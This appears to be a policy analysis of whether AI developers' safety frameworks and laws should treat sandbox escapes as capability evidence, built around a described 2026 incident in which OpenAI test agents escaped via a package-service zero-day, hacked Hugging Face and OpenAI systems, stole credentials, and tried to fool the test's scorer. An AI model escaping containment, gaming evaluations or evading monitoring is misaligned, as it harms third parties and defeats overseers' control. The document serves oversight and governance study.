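# Should a lab's own containment failures count as results in its capability evaluations?

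## Capability tests, sandboxes and danger thresholds

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing them. They run these tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. A dozen developers have also published policies on what they must do about severe risks. Under most of these policies, if a model shows dangerous enough abilities, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing it or, in some cases, before developing it further. In July 2026, models escaped their sandbox during a hacking test run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test's answers.

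OpenAI then had to decide how to classify the event. It was a security incident, since the models had compromised another company's production systems. But the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and they had just hacked a real target. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and also offered it as information about "what models are now capable of". The question is whether a company should count such an event, as it would count a test score, when it decides how dangerous its model is.

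### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do by itself or help a person do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno distinguishes it from an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. Propensity is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do, under stated conditions. A model could be able to break into a server and almost never try. Musheno treats the July break-in as a problem of both capability and alignment, in which a dangerous ability served a goal the operators had not intended.

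Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that catch some of what the refusals miss. Testers usually remove most of this protection for a capability evaluation, because a model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that cannot write it. Companies also cannot count on refusals to last, because users find wordings that get around them and a thief with a copy of the model could train them away. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

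Testers ask the model to attack things when it has the fewest restraints of its own, and they depend on the sandbox to contain it. After testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is reassuring about the public products, but it matters less for rating the model's ability, because a capability evaluation tests the model without those protections.

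A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, testers surround it with software called a harness, which comprises the model's tools, instructions, network settings, tasks and scoring. The harness gives the model a task, then sends the commands it writes to a computer called the sandbox, which executes them. The harness returns the output to the model, and the cycle of commands and output repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the external world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access or the files it can change.

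Some sandboxes are more restrictive than others. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran its models' commands on isolated virtual computers in the cloud and switched off internet access for some tasks, but still let the models install certain software packages through an internal service. This kind of access lets models work as programmers and hackers normally do, with tools that other people wrote, but it also gives the testers one more thing to secure.

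### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's performance on a capability test depends heavily on the set-up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several things that can improve performance after the main training: further training on the relevant tasks, better prompts, tools for running code or searching the web, and more computing time per answer. Elicitation means using such methods to try to get a model's best performance.

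The differences can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, showing that models that fail a task without tools often succeed once testers equip them better. It also cites a METR finding that, on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

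A model's score, *S(e)*, depends on the set-up *e*, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. For safety purposes, the ability that matters is the highest *S(e)* across every set-up an attacker could use. Testers have tried only some of those set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on that maximum, provided that an attacker could also use the testers' set-ups and that the model did not cheat. OpenAI accordingly regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

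A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, while a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that developers can adapt, sets a demanding standard for concluding that a model lacks an ability. Testers have to find a task that anything with the ability could very likely do, then show that the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious actor might make with full access to the model and its code.

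The proviso about honest scores matters too, because a model may have seen the test questions during training, which would make its score too high. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, a model it was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, after Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI says it then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Scores can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

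An escape can be treated as a test result from conditions that no tester chose. If a model does something while escaping that it never managed in a planned test, the lower bound on its ability should still rise. But because nobody controlled the conditions, the testers may not know how many attempts the model made, what help it had, or whether the barrier was working properly.

### From test to threshold to duty

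A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards, pauses or release decisions to dangerous capabilities. Most are if-then commitments, in which the company says it will take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of ability. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and by December 2025 counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Eight include conditions for halting development.

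Thresholds are mostly described in words, whereas tests produce numbers, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores mean it has reached a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance, for each one, a score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as probing by human experts. The group then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. A formal decision about which threshold a model has reached and whether its safeguards are enough is called a risk determination.

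What a lab must do depends on the level a model reaches. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Astra went through this process in about a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It tightened security around the model, extended its monitoring and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more benchmarks and expert-led trials against well-defended software, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the company's first model with that rating. OpenAI also said it now considered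 the safeguards sufficient for release.

The evidence at each step came from tests that OpenAI had planned. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the break-in and the Astra results as separate developments, both reasons to slow down.

The rules for ending a pause are less developed than the rules for starting one. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a long search of the literature for what must be true before a company resumes work. Its author found no numbers and no solid framework, mainly the recurring phrase that risk should be "reduced to an acceptable level". The one real exception was security standards for protecting a model from theft. This gap matters for incidents because a company that pauses work after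 an escape will eventually have to say what has changed.

### Containment failures and their kinds

A containment failure is any event in which a model being trained or tested reaches something the testers meant to keep from it, whatever the cause. The term does not imply that the model or the testers were at fault.

An escape is a containment failure in which the model gets past a working barrier. A model that uses a connection the testers left open by mistake has not escaped in this sense, no matter how much damage it then does.

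A harness fault is an error by the testers, such as an open network connection or an unsolvable task, that causes a containment failure or makes one more likely. For example, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model under development had reached the internet and hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

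A near miss is an attempted or partial escape that caused no outside harm. A possible example is the episode behind *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. OpenAI suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, then restored access weeks later.

One event can be both an escape and the product of a harness fault. In the July break-in, the models got past network restrictions that OpenAI had deliberately put in place by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker at the time, which points to an escape. Yet OpenAI also found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and it named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes. A task that no one can solve honestly gives a model a reason to look elsewhere for the answer but not the skill to get there, and a rating of ability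 should be based on that skill.

### Three possible answers

If a model escapes during a hacking test and enters another company's systems, one answer is that the escape triggers the threshold automatically. The lab must treat the model as having reached the relevant level from that day, and its duties begin at once. Some of OpenAI's critics came close to this position in July. In a Fortune article (2026) on whether the July models had crossed OpenAI's own danger thresholds, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI said that the model appeared to have met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" of the framework led to the same conclusion. Both were judging one event by the text of one policy, so a general rule that every escape triggers a threshold would go further than either of them did.

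Alternatively, an escape could create a presumption that the model is over the threshold, which the lab would have to rebut. It could do so, for example, by showing that the barrier had not been working, or by repeating the conditions under control and finding that the model failed despite a serious effort at elicitation. METR's template also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability must put the required protections in place or halt until it can. OpenAI acted in much this way over Astra in early August, when it tightened controls because it could not exclude the Critical level. The presumption in that case came from doubtful test results rather than an escape.

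The remaining answer is that an escape is one piece of evidence among others. The people who make the risk determination consider it alongside benchmark scores and expert reports, and decide how much weight to give it. This answer best fits OpenAI's existing policy, under which a finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also fits the company's plan after the break-in. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would complete its investigation and then review the matter under the framework with the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board. It had already deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, but it announced this as a response to the incident rather than a duty that followed from a threshold.

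## What safety frameworks and laws accept as evidence

The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow an escape to affect a model's capability rating, but let the company decide how much. California and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents. The EU's rules can also lead a developer to redo its risk assessment after an incident, but neither California nor the EU requires a new capability rating.

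### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tracks these because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

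A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with fairly good defences), or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that attackers could use in practice.

A model qualifies as Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

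These thresholds describe abilities without naming a test, so a model could show it meets one at any time, including during an escape. A single event could hardly meet the requirement for success in many systems and at all severity levels. It could meet the wording about novel strategies, which sets no minimum number, but someone would have to judge whether the strategy was novel and the target hardened.

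At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause to give the company time to work out further protections. The halt has no fixed length, and OpenAI writes the standard it must meet to resume development.

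OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair and can act without the group. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A small number of people inside the company therefore decide whether an ambiguous escape counts.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can consider

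The group works from a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". An escape during one of those tests would belong in the report. If a model found the answers outside the sandbox, for example, its score would no longer measure how well it could solve the problems itself. If staff used the escape only to interpret the score, the model could appear less capable, because they would discard the stolen answers even if stealing them took more skill than the test did.

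The clause on "the totality of available evidence" is broader. OpenAI's one example of such evidence is information about how sound its evaluation methods are, but an example doesn't usually limit a phrase this general. On the more natural reading, the group can cite an escape as direct evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, though a narrower reading would confine the clause to facts about tests. The group can also ask for any deeper work it chooses, which could include a careful reconstruction of a break-in.

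However, no clause requires the group to consider incidents such as the escape before it decides. If the automated scores stay below the levels that OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action.

A model that escapes may also have no rating to reopen. The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art. It applies to a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, in which case the company picks a version to assess. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases, but a research prototype could escape before anyone has made that decision.

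OpenAI has several clauses about new information, but most lead to a review of safeguards. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company will start work on safeguards before any formal determination. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This second clause fits an escape from a working sandbox best, because the escape is clearly evidence of a failed safeguard.

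A fast-track clause comes closer to reopening a rating. OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because of "a change in our understanding of model safety". An escape could easily be such a change. But the clause only speeds up the review, and the group can still leave the rating unchanged.

### Escapes as a failure of safeguards

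In explaining why the High level in cybersecurity matters, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring, and to act for long periods without direction, "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The ability to escape a sandbox is therefore one reason for the threshold, although the threshold's wording doesn't mention it.

The framework also has research categories, abilities that OpenAI studies but has not given High and Critical levels. One of them, Undermining Safeguards, covers both the ability and the propensity to act against the protections placed on a model. If a model is already High or Critical in cybersecurity, for example, and staff discover that it can or does undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. The discovery makes safety harder to prove but does not change the cybersecurity rating.

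In an appendix, OpenAI similarly lists "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions. It also suggests "canary evaluations", in which testers ask a model to get past weaker versions of the company's security controls. If the model can't get past the weaker versions, the company has some reason to trust the real ones. If a model has already got past the real controls, no canary test is needed to show that this argument fails.

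There is good reason to treat an escape as a failure of safeguards, because the attempt is evidence about the model's behaviour and its success may show that a barrier was weak. If the model needed serious hacking skill to get out, the logs of the escape are also evidence about its hacking ability. The framework does not prohibit OpenAI from using them for both purposes.

### The announced rewrite

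On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to connect monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, most of which it had imagined in 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported, though the company said the incident had underlined the urgency.

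OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it rated Astra Critical and justified the rating with the existing definition.

No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The best indication of its direction is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

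The guidelines OpenAI published with that argument include a part on investigating misalignment incidents. If the company carries this into the new framework, an unexplained escape could delay a training run even when the model's capability rating hasn't changed. That would give incidents consequences without settling whether they count as capability results.

### Anthropic's arguments in place of fixed tests

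Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, includes thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, substituting for the rare experts needed to develop new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of these concerns hacking ability, so an escape could not move a model across a line equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

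The threshold for misaligned systems is the most relevant to an escape. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. These traits must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's main near-term concern is AI systems used inside AI companies, where they might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

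For systems past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. The argument might rely on tests showing that the models can't carry out the sabotage, on monitoring, or on evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. An escape could undermine any of these. If a model escaped unnoticed, the developer would have to explain why anyone should trust its monitoring.

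Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for arguments instead of fixed scores. It also admits that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. If a critic said that an escape defeats the argument for safety and Anthropic disagreed, the policy would have no fixed test to settle the matter. Anthropic also presents the arguments as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Its own plan for misaligned systems is to publish Risk Reports covering their abilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk.

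### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, also has lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Under these conditions, an unchanged model's escape would not by itself call for a new assessment.

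An escape could count as evidence that a model has reached an "alert threshold", a warning level that Google DeepMind sets below a Critical Capability Level. The company allows alert thresholds to be based on evaluation results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", which could include an incident. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. The plan usually involves new protections, but if the model's abilities are still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead.

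Google DeepMind also says it tries to learn from monitoring its released models, including from incidents in the risk areas the framework covers. It uses those lessons to improve its tools, training, processes, policies and response efforts. Once a model has reached a critical level, the company can also consider the past frequency and severity of related events when deciding whether protections have reduced the risk enough. An incident can therefore make it harder to show that such a model is safe to release, even if the incident played no part in the model's rating.

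Google DeepMind classes cyber risk as misuse, meaning that a hostile person uses the model to cause harm. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, from September 2025, set the critical level for cybersecurity at roughly the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. A model that breaks out by itself has no hostile user, so the company would have to infer how much the same skill would help an attacker.

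Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* also starts from outcomes that attackers might cause. One is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. A model is rated Critical if it would uniquely enable such an outcome, and Meta would then stop development. It is rated High if it would significantly help but not be enough to cause the outcome, and Meta would then not release it. A real break-in would be relevant to judging what the model can do, but Meta would still have to ask whether attackers could have done the same with existing tools.

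### Ratings that already rely on events

OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to use evidence from outside planned tests when they assess AI research capabilities. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement is by causing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months, which the company would observe in its own work. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if it saw AI progress double in speed, or expected it to, and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase.

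Google DeepMind says tests for misuse have to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than the company puts into testing it. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use models for AI research, so if its own researchers haven't seen a large acceleration, it considers that decent evidence that the model can't yet produce one.

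This is a reason not to conclude from an uneventful record that a model is safe. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a success, which still raises the lower bound on the model's ability. After a break-in, the developer has to establish how well defended the system was, as it would for the target in a planned test.

### A separate process for incidents

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

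OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks. For hacking, Tier 2 and Tier 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Examples of Tier 3 behaviour include finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help, and running an operation from start to finish with no human involved. Investigators could look for either behaviour in the logs of an escape as well as in a test. The framework also has tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI describes as mostly exploratory. Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to "reliably evade detection", which one unnoticed escape would suggest but not prove.

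OpenAI handles incidents under a separate procedure, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff first decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team then contains it and investigates its root cause, scope and impact. Afterward, the company fixes the underlying causes, may hold a retrospective, and checks whether the law requires a report. OpenAI's description of this process includes no requirement to send the findings to the Safety Advisory Group or reconsider the model's tier.

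Two clauses elsewhere in the document connect the two processes. The first lists evidence that risk assessments can use, including investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" where applicable. An incident can therefore influence a tier, but the clause mentions only the kinds of incident that the law defines. OpenAI could still consider an escape outside those definitions as internal information, since its list of sources isn't exhaustive.

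The second clause covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident, it will carry out a risk assessment and update its report on the model as appropriate. Since risk assessments use the tiers, an incident could lead the company to reconsider a model's tier, but the clause does not create a presumption that the tier should rise.

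Incident reporting and capability ratings remained separate after the break-in. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new procedure under which any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership. The procedure determines how soon outsiders learn of an incident, which is useful to anyone who wants to challenge a rating, but it doesn't determine how the incident affects the rating.

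### "Critical safety incident" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
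- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An escape that exposed another company's data but injured nobody could probably qualify only under the fourth definition, if at all.

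The exception for evaluations makes sense because safety researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and they would do this less if every deception became a reportable incident. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls, so a test of ordinary hacking skill doesn't obviously qualify. If a model in a hacking test secretly attacked the sandbox itself, its developer could not rely on the exception merely because a test was running. The event would still be reportable only if it involved deceiving the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a model that openly broke through a barrier might meet neither condition.

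A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't require the developer to rate the model again.

The law does, however, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, so the framework's statement that risk assessments draw on incident investigations has some legal force. The words "if applicable" in that statement leave the company considerable discretion. A developer that wrote a firmer rule into its own framework would take on a stricter obligation than the law itself imposes.

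### "Serious incident" in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike SB 53's definition, this one has no exception for behaviour inside an evaluation, but it does not cover an escape that causes none of the listed harms.

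Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

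The Code also goes further than California by requiring a developer to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, as well as near misses involving that model or a similar one. An attempted escape that harmed nobody could therefore reopen a risk assessment in the EU, though the developer would still decide whether its case held and whether the model belonged in a higher tier.

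The table compares the main texts on these points.

| Text | Can an unplanned event affect a capability rating? | What does an incident require? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Yes, as part of the totality of evidence | A review of safeguards if evidence shows they aren't working |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, incident investigations can inform risk assessments | Investigation, repair and any legally required report |
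| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Possibly, by weakening the argument for safety; no threshold listed above concerns hacking | Depends on the company's judgment of the risk |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Possibly, through an alert threshold | An assessment and response plan if the model reaches an alert threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer's framework | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
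| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if a new risk assessment leads to one | A report within 2 to 15 days, and an updated model report if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |

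## The Hugging Face break-in measured against OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety framework lets an escape count towards a capability rating but leaves the decision to the company. The July 2026 break-in is a good case study because some of what the models did closely resembles OpenAI's description of Critical hacking ability. It is also unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the times of the main events to the minute. The same day, three outside researchers who had spent six days at the company published their own account of the models' behaviour.

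### The test and the two models

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent (one running copy of a model, with its own tools and sandbox) receives a program with a specified flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. As is usual in a capability evaluation, OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses on its public products.

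About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran an unnamed internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The internal model was similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. A small number of staff used it for research, and the company never intended to release it.

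The internal model's agents led the main attack, while Sol's agents mostly reused what others had found. One Sol agent repeated an existing attack on a different Hugging Face server and obtained limited information about that server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further. Other Sol agents used exposed or shared credentials to read or copy small amounts of private data.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

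During a short pause in the tests, OpenAI repaired its internal software package service, which agents had damaged in earlier runs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days.

Soon after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through a zero-day in the package service. Later that day, agents also turned the service into a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. On 9 July, two agents running the internal model took full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes, each acting separately. One of them then tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got around them through the package service.

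Also on 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login requirement. They did not breach Modal's own platform, but they later used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

Early on 11 July, agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the production servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining this first foothold, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines).

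By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They had also taken private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never went live.

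Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it announced that an AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the package service, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, which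 strongly suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents attacking OpenAI's research systems set off the alert on 19 July. This activity was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI treats it as a separate chain of events.

That day, agents broke out of the package service's container, a software barrier around the program, and took full control of the machine it ran on. In another test run, agents of a second internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to give themselves administrator access to the package service again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this second model came from the same family as Astra. OpenAI describes it as a distinct model with different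 later training, the stage at which much of a model's behaviour takes shape.

Agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI cloud cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and made changes that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal systems to the internet. At 17:34 an agent solved a hacking challenge as the test intended. Staff began shutting down the runs three minutes later. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

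### What METR and Redwood found

The three outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

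Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first announcement had said the models were after the test's solutions. Within hours of starting the message board, however, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw.

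OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and they gained nothing on the test by continuing to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, gives looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack, but adds that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

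The inquiry had significant limits. OpenAI restricted it to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It also excluded the extent of the security damage and the causes of the behaviour in training. The researchers could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

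The researchers used most of that access to have Sol read the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and describing agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries that agents had made while practising how to fool the scorer, though all the false entries the researchers found were small tests.

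These problems make the figures approximate and the account of motives somewhat uncertain. They matter less for a capability rating, which depends on which systems the agents got into and how. Most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI has an interest in how its models are rated, but the security company CrowdStrike helped check the key findings, and Hugging Face had already detected the attack independently.

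### "Without human intervention"

A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical criteria, so a gap in the evidence for the first, on zero-day exploits, would not rule out a Critical rating.

That criterion requires the model to work "without human intervention", and the July agents almost certainly did. OpenAI wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Its staff chose the tasks, started the runs and provided the tools, but the framework allows tools. The agents then picked their own targets, found the flaws and wrote the attacks.

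The attack still ran without human help, even though it used credentials that people had accidentally left in public places. Human attackers use leaked credentials too, and doing so doesn't mean they had an accomplice. The people who intervened during the attack were Hugging Face's defenders.

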